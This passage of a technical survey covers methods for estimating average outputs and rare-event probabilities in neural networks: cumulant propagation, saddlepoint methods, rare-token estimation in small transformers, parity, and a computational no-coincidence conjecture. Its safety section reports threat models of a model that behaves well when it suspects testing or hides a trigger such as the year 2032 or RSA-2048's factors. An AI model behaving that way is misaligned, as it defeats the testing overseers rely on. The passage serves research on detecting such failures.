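The usual approximation for the covariance of two ReLU activations then becomes inaccurate. When the pre-activations have mean 0, this approximation is a quarter of their covariance. The table shows its error for standard normal pre-activations.

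| Correlation of pre-activations | Approximate covariance | Exact covariance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.296 |
| $-0.9$ | $-0.225$ | $-0.154$ |

Kuang and Lin's exact covariances add little in a wide random network, but they could matter much more in a trained network with many pairs like those in the last two rows.

Exact covariances don't help if the pre-activations aren't close to Gaussian. The central limit theorem no longer applies if training produces a neuron that depends mainly on one neuron in the previous layer. Suppose $X$ is the ReLU of a standard normal variable, and the next neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(X-1)$. The true average is 0.083. Treating $X$ as a Gaussian with the correct mean and variance gives 0.046, and making the network wider doesn't change this error.

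### How training lines up small correlations

A neuron that takes input from all the activations in the previous layer can be a harder case, because training can align many correlations that are each too small to notice.

Suppose a layer has 256 activations. They are independent standard normal variables, except that one input in 256 has a feature that raises half of them by 1 and lowers the other half by 1. Any two activations then have a correlation of about $\pm0.004$, a sixteenth of what is typical in the first layer of a random network of this width. The third-order cumulants are about as small, so an algorithm would seem to lose nothing by dropping all of these correlations and cumulants.

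The next layer takes a weighted sum of the activations, with weights of typical size $\sqrt{2/256}=0.088$. If the weights are random, the weighted shifts mostly cancel, and the feature changes a neuron's pre-activation by about 1.4, which is no more than the usual variation between inputs. If every weight has the same sign as the shift in its activation, the feature raises the pre-activation by $256\times0.088=22.6$.

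Gradient descent produces such weights whenever a stronger response to the feature would reduce the loss, because it then pushes each weight in the direction of its activation's shift. The individual changes can be small. Moving every weight by a tenth of its typical size adds 2.3 to the response, more than random weights usually give.

With a bias of $-5$, the neuron is active almost only when the feature is present, and its average activation is 0.069. Its pre-activation has a variance of 4.0, a third cumulant of 45 and a fourth cumulant of about 1,000. With random weights, the third cumulant would typically be about 0.01. The next table starts from the Gaussian estimate and adds the first term of the diagram formula for each higher cumulant.

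| Highest cumulant used | Estimated average | Equivalent samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0046 | 290 |
| 3 | 0.094 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 4 |
| Exact | 0.069 | exact |

The Gaussian estimate is 15 times too low and hardly better than answering 0, which is as accurate as averaging 256 samples. Adding the third cumulant helps a lot, but adding the fourth makes the estimate almost nine times too high. Choosing a larger $K$ does not help because the terms grow here, whereas in a wide random network each term is smaller than the last, which makes it safe to stop.

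Conditioning on whether this one feature is present corrects the estimate, because the pre-activation is exactly Gaussian in each case. Weighting the results for the two cases by 1/256 and 255/256 gives 0.069. Engineers did the same for circuits when they conditioned on a stem whose branches meet again. But this requires knowing which feature to condition on, and the means and covariances don't identify it.

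A milder version of the same problem appeared in the contest, which used random networks. To save computation, the contestant ely2sh ran 1,024 trial inputs and deleted neurons that were rarely active. Deleting neurons active in only a few trials left the error almost unchanged at about $2.3\times10^{-7}$. Raising the cutoff to 16 trials doubled the error, although it made the network only about 7% narrower, and raising it to 64 made the error more than 50 times as large as it was originally. Even random networks can thus depend heavily on neurons that are active 1% to 6% of the time, and a neuron trained to detect something rare could matter even more.

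Wu and colleagues expect that an estimator for trained networks will need information about how training produced the weights, so that it can treat the part that training has shaped separately from the part that is still random.

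## Estimating rare events from a few cumulants

Since a probability is the average of an output that is always 0 or 1, propagation methods can also estimate the chance that a value exceeds a high threshold. But low-order cumulants mostly describe typical values and give little information about extreme ones.

### What the mean and variance leave open

Suppose an output $X$ has mean 0 and variance 1. If it is Gaussian, it is 4 or more with a probability of 3.2 in 100,000. For an arbitrary distribution with this mean and variance, Cantelli's inequality gives the upper limit

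$$P(X\ge a)\le\frac1{1+a^2}.$$

At $a=4$ the limit is 1/17, almost 1,900 times the Gaussian value. A variable that equals 4 with probability 1/17 and $-1/4$ otherwise attains this limit. A variable that is $\pm 1$ with equal probability has the same mean and variance but never reaches 4.

Further cumulants narrow the range slowly. If all the cumulants of $X$ up to order $2m$ match those of a standard Gaussian, then for the orders in the table, the largest possible probability is $\left(\sum_{k=0}^{m} \mathrm{He}_k(4)^2/k!\right)^{-1}$, where $\mathrm{He}_k$ are the Hermite polynomials.

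| Cumulants match up to order | Largest possible $P(X\ge4)$ | Multiple of the Gaussian value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/17 | 1,900 |
| 4 | 1/130 | 240 |
| 6 | 1/580 | 54 |
| 8 | 1/1,687 | 19 |
| 12 | 1/4,613 | 7 |

The smallest possible probability is 0 in every row. Even when twelve cumulants are known, the event might never happen, or it might happen seven times as often as it would under the Gaussian.

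### The Edgeworth correction

The first correction in the Edgeworth series uses the third cumulant, $\kappa_3$. With $g$ for the standard normal density, it gives

$$P(X\ge a)\approx P(\text{Gaussian}\ge a)+\frac{\kappa_3}6\,(a^2-1)\,g(a).$$

A third cumulant of 0.1, which is a slight skew, raises the estimate by only 12% at $a=2$. At $a=4$ it adds 3.3 in 100,000 to the Gaussian value of 3.2 in 100,000, roughly doubling the estimate. A third cumulant of $-0.1$ subtracts the same amount at $a=4$, which makes the estimated probability negative.

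Real distributions with these cumulants exist. The sum of 400 independent exponential waiting times, shifted and scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, has a third cumulant of 0.1. The probability that it is at least 4 is 7.9 in 100,000. Its negative has a third cumulant of $-0.1$, and the probability that it is at least 4 is 0.9 in 100,000.

### Saddlepoint and large-deviation methods

The saddlepoint method makes its Gaussian approximation out at the threshold instead of at the mean. It uses the cumulant generating function $K(t)=\ln\mathbb{E}[e^{tX}]$, and works in three steps:

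1. Multiply the probability of each value $x$ by $e^{tx}$ and rescale, which gives large values more weight. The new distribution has mean $K'(t)$ and variance $K''(t)$.
2. Choose $t$ so that $K'(t)=a$. The threshold is now in the middle of the distribution, where a Gaussian approximation usually works well.
3. Undo the reweighting, which gives

$$P(X\ge a)\approx\frac{e^{K(t)-ta}}{t\sqrt{2\pi K''(t)}}.$$

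This estimate is always positive. The table compares it with the Edgeworth correction, in chances per million, for the sum of waiting times and for its mirror image.

| Estimate of $P(X\ge4)$ | Third cumulant $+0.1$ | Third cumulant $-0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 32 | 32 |
| Edgeworth, first correction | 65 | $-1.8$ |
| Saddlepoint, first three cumulants only | 78 | 7.0 |
| Saddlepoint, full $K$ | 85 | 9.5 |
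| True value | 79 | 9.1 |

Large-deviation theory keeps only the exponential factor $e^{K(t)-ta}$, which is an upper bound on the probability for any positive $t$. In the first column, the smallest value of this bound is about 850 per million, roughly 11 times too high. The theory is more useful for the average of $n$ independent copies of $X$. Harald Cramér showed that the probability of this average exceeding $a$ shrinks roughly like $e^{-nI(a)}$, where $I(a)$ is the largest value of $ta-K(t)$.

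Both methods require $K(t)$ at values of $t$ far from zero. The cumulants are the derivatives of $K$ at $t=0$, whereas the first column of the table depends on $K$ near $t=3.3$. A few cumulants may be enough to extrapolate that far, as they nearly are here, but not always. For example, with a third cumulant of $-0.1$ and no higher ones, the equation $K'(t)=a$ has no solution when $a$ exceeds 5.

For a sum of independent variables, $K$ is easy to find because it is the sum of the $K$ functions of the individual variables. Nobody has a formula for $K$ when $X$ is the output of a trained network. Estimating $\mathbb{E}[e^{tX}]$ from random inputs is also hard, because most of the average comes from the rare inputs with outputs near the threshold. For some computations, such as $z^6$ with a Gaussian $z$, this average is infinite for every positive $t$.

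### A threshold at the end of a random network

Wu and colleagues tested cumulant propagation on rare events in random networks of width 256 with four hidden layers. They replaced the last ReLU with a function that is 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the function's average output is the probability that its input exceeds 3. In networks like these, a neuron's input at that depth has a standard deviation of about 0.9, and its mean varies between neurons by about 1.1. The probability of exceeding 3 can therefore be 2% for one neuron and two in a million for another.

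The experiment used the factorized algorithm with $K=3$ on 205 random seeds and grouped the results into seven ranges of true probability, each covering a factor of ten. For a threshold function, the first correction in the diagram formula is the Edgeworth correction given above.

The algorithm used about as many FLOPs as $N=5{,}695$ runs of the network. Its relative error stayed under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than $1/N$, or about 1.8 in a million. Plain sampling with $N$ runs has a relative error of about 1,000% at that probability, and would need about 6 million runs to reach 30%.

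Wu and colleagues compared it with four baselines. Below $1/N$, they ranked as follows, from best to worst:

- **Sampling with cumulant extrapolation** estimates the mean, variance and third cumulant of the threshold's input from samples, then applies the same formula as cumulant propagation.
- **Sampling with Gaussian extrapolation** uses only the mean and variance and assumes that the input is Gaussian.
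- **Answering zero** always has a relative error of 100%.
- **Plain sampling** does worse than answering zero at these probabilities.

Cumulant propagation beat all four other methods down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times lower than $1/N$. At still lower probabilities, no method did much better than an estimate of zero.

The comparison also shows that the advantage comes from the higher cumulants. Gaussian extrapolation is about equally accurate whether the mean and variance come from sampling or from propagation, so most of its error comes from ignoring the higher cumulants. Sampling doesn't measure those cumulants very precisely. For a nearly Gaussian variable with variance 1, an estimate of the third cumulant from 5,695 samples has a typical error of 0.03. At 4 standard deviations from the mean, that error alone changes the Edgeworth estimate by about a third of the Gaussian probability.

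Random networks have unusually well-behaved tails. The input to the threshold is close to Gaussian, and its extreme values usually arise because many activations are each a little higher or lower than normal. The same thing happens to a lesser degree on ordinary inputs, so a description of ordinary inputs can be extrapolated to the extremes. The extrapolation still has a limit, because the effect of a given third cumulant, relative to the Gaussian probability, is 2.6 times as large at 5.5 standard deviations as at 4.

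### Rare tokens in small language models

A trained network can have a separate mechanism that operates only on rare inputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied rare outputs in three small trained transformers, with 1, 2 and 4 layers. (This is Gabriel Wu. "Wu and colleagues" refers to Wilson Wu and coauthors.) Transformers are the type of network behind current chatbots. A transformer reads a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The rare event was a chosen token receiving the highest logit.

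They used eight input distributions, each with tokens drawn independently. These included hexadecimal characters, Python code ending in a colon, English words, Spanish text and a prompt with a repeated pattern. For each distribution and model, they ran the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs and chose up to 256 output tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. At $10^{-9}$ they would expect a token to appear only about four times, so the lowest reference values are rough. Each estimation method could then use at most about 65,000 runs.

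Two of the methods use activation extrapolation, which fits a simple distribution to the network's activations or logits and reads the rare probability off that distribution. Gaussian Logit Difference measures how far the chosen token's logit falls below the highest one and treats the gap as Gaussian. (The version they tested adjusts the Gaussian formula with fitted constants.) Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) applies the presumption of independence:

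1. Record the last activation vector for $n$ random inputs, and change coordinates so that the components are uncorrelated and have variance 1.
2. Find the shortest vector in these coordinates that would make the model output the chosen token.
3. Split each activation into its component along that direction and everything else.
4. Combine every first part with every second part, and find the fraction of the $n^2$ combinations that produce the token.

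Sorting the first parts avoids going through all 4.3 billion combinations. If both parts contribute equally to the event, QLD needs about $1/\sqrt p$ samples instead of $1/p$ for an event of probability $p$. Recombining doesn't help if the event depends on only one part.

The other two methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a distribution $q$ that makes the event more common, and weight each one by $p(x)/q(x)$ to correct for the change, where $p$ is the original distribution. ITGIS keeps the tokens independent but favors those that tend to raise the chosen logit. MHIS takes a random walk through whole inputs and favors those with a high logit, so it can find combinations of tokens that raise the logit together. Like the saddlepoint method, MHIS reweights inputs exponentially, but it runs the network on them instead of assuming a Gaussian.

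Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability $p$ by

$$\frac p{\hat p}-\ln\frac p{\hat p}-1,$$

which is 0 for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. The table gives the average scores, where lower is better. The best constant represents plain sampling, which would almost never see these events.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
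|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

An importance-sampling method performed best in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution. QLD performed best in the other, which was Spanish text with the one-layer model. Gaussian Logit Difference was barely better than a constant estimate, which suggests that a mean and variance carry little information about the tail of a trained model's output distribution.

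Giving QLD many more samples improved its score, but the score leveled off before matching that of importance sampling. Wu and Hilton conclude that the independence assumption limits QLD. They still expect importance sampling to fail when nobody can find an input that triggers the event, such as SHA-256 producing a particular output.

### What researchers have tried since

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and inputs as Wu and Hilton but objected to how the estimates had been scored. Wu and Hilton's loss is infinite when an estimate is 0, so they had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu instead used a loss that stays finite at 0 and lets the user choose how heavily to penalize underestimates.

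Their own method, GA-AMLS, splits a rare event into stages. Nine stages with a 1-in-10 chance each, for example, give a probability of $10^{-9}$. It starts with a population of activation vectors and measures how close each comes to producing the chosen token. At each stage it discards the worst, copies the rest and moves the copies at random, while keeping them plausible under a distribution fitted to ordinary activations.

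The ranking depended on how heavily underestimates were penalized relative to overestimates. When the two counted about equally, GA-AMLS beat all the earlier methods on the 1- and 4-layer models and tied with QLD on the 2-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD beat GA-AMLS because QLD tends to overestimate. Importance sampling often returned exactly 0 for the rarest tokens, so its earlier lead was probably due in part to the fitted formula.

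GA-AMLS still depends on an assumption about the tail. Its fitted distribution treats the coordinates as independent and gives each one heavier tails than a Gaussian. During tuning, Gaussian versions typically had about five times the loss. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates, mostly on hexadecimal inputs, to a mismatch between the fitted tail and the real one.

Gabriel Wu's thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025), studies a family of estimators that follow activations through the whole network. Other work deals with longer outputs. According to Parulekar and Liu, Angell and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. They sample from a version of the model steered toward harmful answers, then reweight the results. Jones and colleagues (2025) instead use extreme value theory to forecast how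 the risk grows from a small evaluation to full deployment.

*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* measures failures in an interpolated version of the model, where they are common, and extrapolates back to the original. The method applies to any pass/fail test, but the extrapolation relies on an empirical straight-line relationship that may not hold elsewhere.

### Use in training and safety assessment

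A model that fails once in 100 million uses will probably pass a million tests, but it would fail about ten times in a billion uses. A change in the inputs can also make a rare failure common, especially if someone searches for inputs that cause it. *Probabilistic Methods*, part of a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists low-probability estimation among its open problems.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* uses the example of an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest a catastrophic action. The usual precaution is adversarial training, in which testers look for inputs that cause bad behavior and train the model on them. This can't help with inputs the testers don't find. A model might also deliberately behave well when it suspects it is being tested. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model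 that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

For such a model, a rough estimate could be enough. The Alignment Research Center argues that a model acting deliberately would cause catastrophes far more often than a harmless model would by accident, so the estimate would only have to be accurate enough to distinguish the two rates.

Developers could also train a model to lower the estimated probability. With importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training, because the estimate depends on finding bad inputs. Activation extrapolation doesn't need such inputs, so Wu and Hilton still consider it promising despite its worse scores.

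### When the danger lies in the dropped correlations

The Alignment Research Center also describes a detector that raises an alarm only when an action is extreme in 20 directions at once. If a feature for each direction is active on 1% of inputs and the features are independent, the probability of an alarm is $10^{-40}$.

Now suppose that one input in a billion contains a trigger that activates all 20 features together. The true probability is then about $10^{-9}$, which is $10^{31}$ times the estimate from the means alone. But the trigger gives each pair of features a correlation of only about one in 10 million, so including all 190 covariances raises the estimate by only 0.2%. Nearly all of the true probability comes from the cumulant of order 20, so a method that drops small or high-order correlations would miss the event.

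Fitting a better model of the activations doesn't necessarily improve estimates of rare events. The Alignment Research Center notes that a "lethality" feature could be important for predicting catastrophes but almost useless for describing typical inputs. A method that learns features by how well they describe the whole distribution is unlikely to find it. The center considers how to find a better criterion for learning features a major open question.

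*Low Probability Estimation*, an essay by a former researcher at the center, raises a different problem. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 test prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability that a prompt has all three is $8\times10^{-12}$. If they always occur together, it is 25 million times as high. The correlation comes from the prompts people write, so studying the network's weights may not reveal it. According to the essay, the center's reply is that an estimator needs only as much information about such correlations as the model has. The former researcher finds this reasonable but doubts that the resulting estimates would predict how often real failures occur.

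The essay describes using the estimates as a training signal as more promising, with an attacker choosing input distributions that make them high. It says the estimates would have to be very reliable for this to be safe.

Even an exact estimate of the probability of catastrophe may not be enough to prevent one. The essay repeats Paul Christiano's example of an AI that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has yet factored. Any distribution that testers can write down today gives the correct factors an astronomically small probability, so the true probability of catastrophe on that distribution is just as tiny. Training would therefore hardly change the behavior, but someone may eventually factor the number. According to the essay, the center acknowledges this problem and expects to need more sophisticated methods, but nobody has yet proposed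 one that solves it.

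## Functions that low-order cumulants cannot see: parity and pseudorandomness

In the detector with 20 features, the low-order correlations were tiny but not zero. In other cases, they can be exactly zero even though the variables are completely dependent.

Let $x$ and $y$ be independent signs, each $+1$ or $-1$ with probability 1/2, and let $z=xy$. All three have mean 0. Every pair is independent, since knowing $x$ leaves $xy$ equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. But any two determine the third, because the product $xyz=x^2y^2$ always equals 1. The means and covariances are all zero, so the joint third cumulant equals the mean of this product, which is 1.

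The probability that all three signs are $+1$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{(1+x)(1+y)(1+z)}8\Big]=\frac{1+\mathbb{E}[xyz]}8.$$

The true value is 1/4, because $z$ is $+1$ whenever $x$ and $y$ both are. An estimator that tracks only means and covariances sets $\mathbb{E}[xyz]$ to zero and gives 1/8.

### Parity

The parity of $n$ signs is their product, $p=x_1x_2\cdots x_n$, which for bits is their XOR. Any $n$ of the $n+1$ variables $x_1,\ldots,x_n,p$ are independent, so every cumulant that mixes $n$ or fewer of them is zero. The joint cumulant of all $n+1$ is 1.

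Suppose a circuit computes $p$ and then multiplies it by $x_1,\ldots,x_n$ again. Its output is always 1, so a single run gives the correct average. Cumulant propagation estimates the average as 0 at every order up to $n$. With 100 signs, tracking every group of up to ten of them (and $p$) means computing about 20 trillion cumulants, and every one that mixes different variables is zero.

The same problem can arise when many variables are generated from very little randomness. Variables are *k-wise independent* if every group of $k$ of them is independent. Multiplying together the signs in each non-empty subset of 10 independent random signs gives 1,023 signs that are 2-wise independent. Their covariances are all zero, so an order-2 estimator treats them as 1,023 separate coin flips and gives a probability of $2^{-1023}$ that all are $+1$. The true probability is 1/1,024, because they are all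 $+1$ exactly when the original 10 signs are.

### Finding a parity

A circuit made only of XOR gates is easy to analyze if we label each gate with the set of inputs whose parity it computes. A gate's set contains the inputs that appear in exactly one of its two incoming sets. If the output's set is empty, the output is always 0, and otherwise it is 1 exactly half the time.

Cumulant propagation can also handle the circuit above if someone specifies which groups of variables to track. Christiano and colleagues mention the option of tracking particular large parities. For 100 signs, a list of 299 groups gives the exact answer of 1, although one of them contains 101 variables. The list is short because it follows the order in which the circuit builds the product.

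An analyst can still find a hidden parity from input-output examples alone. Suppose the output is the XOR of an unknown subset of 100 input bits. Each example gives one linear equation modulo 2, whose 100 unknowns record whether each bit is in the subset. With 110 random examples, solving the equations finds the subset more than 99.9% of the time.

A little noise defeats this method. In the problem called learning parity with noise, each output has, say, a 10% chance of being flipped. Solving 100 equations typically means adding about 50 outputs together for each unknown, and the sum of 50 such outputs is correct with probability only about 0.500007. Even so, 500 examples are enough to identify the correct subset, because it matches about 90% of the outputs and no other subset is likely to come close. But there are $2^{100}$ subsets to check, and the best known algorithms take time that grows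 almost exponentially with the number of bits. Cryptographers rely on this difficulty to build encryption schemes.

Finding an unknown parity is provably hard for methods that work only with averages. In the statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s, a learner can ask for the average of any bounded function of the input and output, but the answer is accurate only to within some tolerance. The $2^{100}$ parities of 100 bits are all uncorrelated with one another, so no function can have a correlation above 0.001 with more than a million of them. A learner with that tolerance may therefore need more than $10^{24}$ queries to find the right one.

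Cumulants are combinations of such averages, so the bound applies to anyone who searches for a hidden parity by measuring cumulants, even very high-order ones, without any hint of which group to measure. It doesn't apply to an analyst who can identify the parity from the wiring.

### Pseudorandom functions and hashes

A pseudorandom function has a short secret key. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish its outputs from those of a random function, even if the algorithm chooses the inputs. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, since a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. But several candidates have survived years of attempts to break them.

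Pseudorandomness often makes the presumption of independence more accurate. Suppose the outputs of a pseudorandom function feed into another efficient circuit that doesn't contain the key. If that circuit's average differed noticeably from its average on independent coin flips, we could use the circuit to tell the function from a random one, which pseudorandomness rules out. So treating the function's outputs as independent must give nearly the right average.

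The presumption fails when a later part of the computation uses the hidden structure. Consider a circuit that encrypts its input with a fixed key, decrypts the result with the same key, and outputs 1 if the first bit is unchanged. The output is always 1. If we treat the inputs to every gate as independent, we model the decrypted bit as a fair coin flip unrelated to the original, and so estimate 1/2. Tracking more low-order correlations is unlikely to help, because cipher designers try to remove them.

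Here the average has a short explanation, which is that each step of the decryption undoes a step of the encryption. An analyst could find this explanation in a clearly laid out circuit. But according to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, most cryptographers believe that anyone can scramble a program so that an efficient observer learns nothing from its code beyond what it outputs. A few runs of the scrambled circuit would still suggest that the average is 1. ARC therefore gives its proposed estimator an explanation along with the weights, and accepts that without one the estimator may miss something that sampling would find immediately.

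SHA-256 has no key, and its circuit is public. Christiano and colleagues estimate that it outputs all zeros with probability $2^{-256}$. They note that small revisions to this estimate are easy to justify. For example, checking one input could change it by about $2^{-256}$. But an argument that raised it to $2^{-128}$ would be a major development in cryptanalysis. They therefore propose using estimates like this one as tests. A good estimator that has the standard argument should stay close to $2^{-256}$ even if someone adds arguments chosen to mislead it.

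### Shallow circuits cannot detect the difference

Some circuits have nearly the same average output on $k$-wise independent bits as on fully independent ones, even when $k$ is small. In 1990 Nathan Linial and Noam Nisan conjectured that this holds for circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates in which an AND or OR gate can take any number of inputs and no path from an input to the output passes through more than $d$ AND or OR gates. Mark Braverman proved the conjecture in 2009.

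He proved that if the circuit has $m$ gates and its inputs are $k$-wise independent fair bits, then the probability that it outputs 1 is within $\varepsilon$ of the probability for fully independent bits, as long as $k$ is at least a certain power of $\log(m/\varepsilon)$. The exponent depends only on the depth $d$. For a fixed depth, $k$ can therefore be far smaller than the number of inputs when the circuit is large.

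The proof approximates the circuit $F$ by a polynomial $f$ of degree at most $k$. This polynomial is never larger than $F$, and its average over independent bits is at most $\varepsilon$ below that of $F$. Each term of $f$ involves at most $k$ bits, so its average is the same for any $k$-wise independent inputs. Writing $\mathbb{E}_k$ for an average over such inputs and $\mathbb{E}$ for one over fully independent bits, we get

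$$\mathbb{E}_k[F]\ge\mathbb{E}_k[f]=\mathbb{E}[f]\ge\mathbb{E}[F]-\varepsilon.$$

Applying the same argument to NOT $F$ gives the upper limit. Most of the work is in showing that a suitable $f$ exists.

The theorem bounds only the absolute error, so it is no use for estimating the probabilities of very rare events. For example, if the 1,000 input bits of an AND gate are 10-wise independent, the probability that they are all 1 is at most the probability that any given ten of them are, which is $2^{-10}$. If the bits are fully independent, the probability is $2^{-1000}$. The two probabilities differ by less than 0.1 percentage points, but the first can be more than $2^{900}$ times the second.

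For small, shallow circuits, the theorem justifies treating the inputs as independent, provided that every group of $k$ inputs is independent, but it doesn't justify treating the gates inside the circuit that way. For example, mean propagation gives 7/16 instead of 3/8 for the circuit $(a\text{ AND }b)\text{ OR }(a\text{ AND }c)$, even though it has fully independent inputs and only two levels.

We could instead estimate the average without random sampling by running the circuit on every outcome of a $k$-wise independent distribution. About $\tfrac k2\log_2n$ coin flips are enough to generate $n$ such bits. For large circuits of fixed depth, this takes far fewer than $2^n$ runs. It is still too slow in practice, since 1,000 inputs and $k=10$ take about $2^{50}$ runs.

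The theorem fails if the circuit may use parity gates. If $n$ bits are chosen at random so that their XOR is 0, any $n-1$ of them are independent, but an XOR gate over all $n$ always outputs 0. With independent bits, it would output 0 half the time. AND and OR gates can also compute parity if the depth can grow with $n$. For 100 bits, a tree of two-input XOR gates needs seven levels, and each XOR gate takes two levels of AND and OR gates. Researchers proved in the early 1980s that at a fixed depth, the number of gates would have to grow faster than any polynomial in $n$.

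Neural networks are not covered either. If $s$ is the number of 1s among $n$ bits, then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2)-\cdots\pm2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-n+1)$$

is 1 when $s$ is odd and 0 when it is even. One hidden layer with $n$ neurons can therefore compute parity.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

In all the examples so far where low-order estimates failed badly, someone could point out a reason. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed more generally that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of $\pi$ turned out to be 3s, he would expect an explanation, though not necessarily a proof.

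The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, whose gates can all be undone. Let $C$ be a reversible circuit that maps $3n$ bits to $3n$ bits. $C$ has property $P$ if no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output that also ends in $n$ zeros.

If $C$ behaved like a random permutation, this would be extremely unlikely. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs ending in $n$ zeros, and each would give such an output with probability about $2^{-n}$. We would therefore expect about $2^n$ such outputs, and the probability of finding none is about $e^{-2^n}$. For $n=10$, this is about $10^{-445}$.

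The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier $V$ which takes a circuit $C$ and a string of advice $\pi$, such that:

- for every circuit with property $P$, there is some advice of polynomial length that makes $V$ accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes $V$ accept.

The verifier only has to recognize structure that could plausibly give $C$ property $P$, not prove that $C$ has it. Suppose a circuit leaves its first $n$ bits alone and scrambles the other $2n$ with no visible pattern. It then has property $P$ with probability about $1/e$, or 37%. The verifier must accept every such circuit that has $P$, and it may also accept the rest, because random circuits almost never have this structure.

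The center tried simpler versions first. One was about why a boolean circuit always outputs 1. But many natural random circuits are constant, and a verifier could run the circuit on a few inputs. According to the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, an even earlier version, about counting triangles in random graphs, turned out to be true, but the setting was too simple to be interesting.

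Reversible circuits don't have the problem with constant outputs. Dunbar and Aaronson cite a 2025 proof by Gay and colleagues that the outputs of a random reversible circuit are nearly independent. Even 2-wise independence is enough to make property $P$ rare. The number of inputs ending in zeros whose outputs also end in zeros would have a mean of $2^n$ and a variance of at most $2^n$, so by Chebyshev's inequality it is 0 with probability at most $2^{-n}$.

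### The neural-network version

Dunbar and Aaronson state a similar conjecture for random tanh networks of width $n$ and depth proportional to $\log n$. They chose tanh because its zero mean makes the correlations between outputs on different inputs decay with depth. In their version, a network has property $P$ if no input in $\{-1,+1\}^n$ gives an output with all $n$ coordinates negative. The requirements on the verifier are the same. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true.

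The printed statement needs a correction. Each input gives an all-negative output with probability $2^{-n}$, so on average one of the $2^n$ inputs does. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks have no such input and so have property $P$. The verifier can't accept all of these networks while rejecting 99% of random ones. Requiring only a fixed half of the output coordinates to be negative would fix this, because there would be about $2^{n/2}$ such inputs on average, and having none would be surprising.

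### Reasons to believe it

The main argument for the conjecture is that there are too few circuits for property $P$ to arise by chance. The center suggests random circuits with $n^2$ layers of $n$ gates, each acting on three bits. At $n=20$ there are at most about $2^{231{,}000}$ such circuits, and each would have property $P$ by chance with probability about $2^{-1{,}500{,}000}$. We would therefore expect no circuit to have it by chance, so any circuit with the property must have it for some other reason.

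This also answers the objection that many mathematical facts are true for no particular reason. Hilton agrees that some are. If it takes 10 bits to specify a possibility that should occur 1% of the time, there are about 1,000 such possibilities, and around 10 of them will occur without any explanation. He applies the principle only when coincidences happen much more often than we would expect from this kind of counting.

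There is also a little experimental evidence. Neyman, a coauthor of the 2022 paper, reports that when the center generated small random reversible circuits with property $P$, it was obvious from looking at each one why it had the property. This may be because $P$ is much more likely to arise from a simple structure than by chance. For example, one of the last $n$ bits can pass through the whole circuit unchanged except for an odd number of NOTs, so that a 0 always becomes a 1. By a rough calculation, the probability of this at $n=10$ is about $2^{-511}$, compared with $2^{-1477}$ for getting $P$ by chance.

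But this is weak evidence for the conjecture, which covers every circuit with property $P$, not just typical ones. At $n=10$, there are so many possible circuits that about $2^{24{,}600}$ of them should have the property by chance, yet random generation would almost never produce one. The conjecture allows for such cases because it is about what happens as $n$ grows, which experiments on small circuits can't test.

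### Reasons to doubt it

One of the center's replies in the comments says that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. If we replaced 99% with 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. This would mean, for example, that every logical formula with no solution has a short proof that it has none. Most experts, including the center's own researchers, think this is unlikely. The center argues that 99% is much easier, because the verifier can reject a circuit for looking ordinary without settling whether it has property $P$.

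The gap between 99% and 100% may be smaller than it seems. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows how to make any such verifier stricter:

1. Take the circuits that the verifier accepts even though they lack property $P$. Call these false positives.
2. Find an efficient procedure that turns any circuit $C$ into another circuit $C'$, which lacks property $P$ exactly when $C$ is a false positive. Complexity theory guarantees that one exists.
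3. Accept $C$ only if the original verifier accepts both $C$ and $C'$, with suitable advice for each.

A circuit with property $P$ still passes, because its $C'$ also has the property. A false positive may now fail. If we also assume that at least some fixed fraction of false positives fail each time, repeating the procedure brings 99% as close to 100% as we like. The author considers this assumption reasonable and is inclined to think the conjecture false. However, the running time may grow exponentially with the required precision, so the argument doesn't reach 100% and doesn't imply NP = coNP.

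A set of personal notes, *refuting NCP*, predicts that the principle holds for many "squishy" systems, meaning roughly compressible ones, but not in general.

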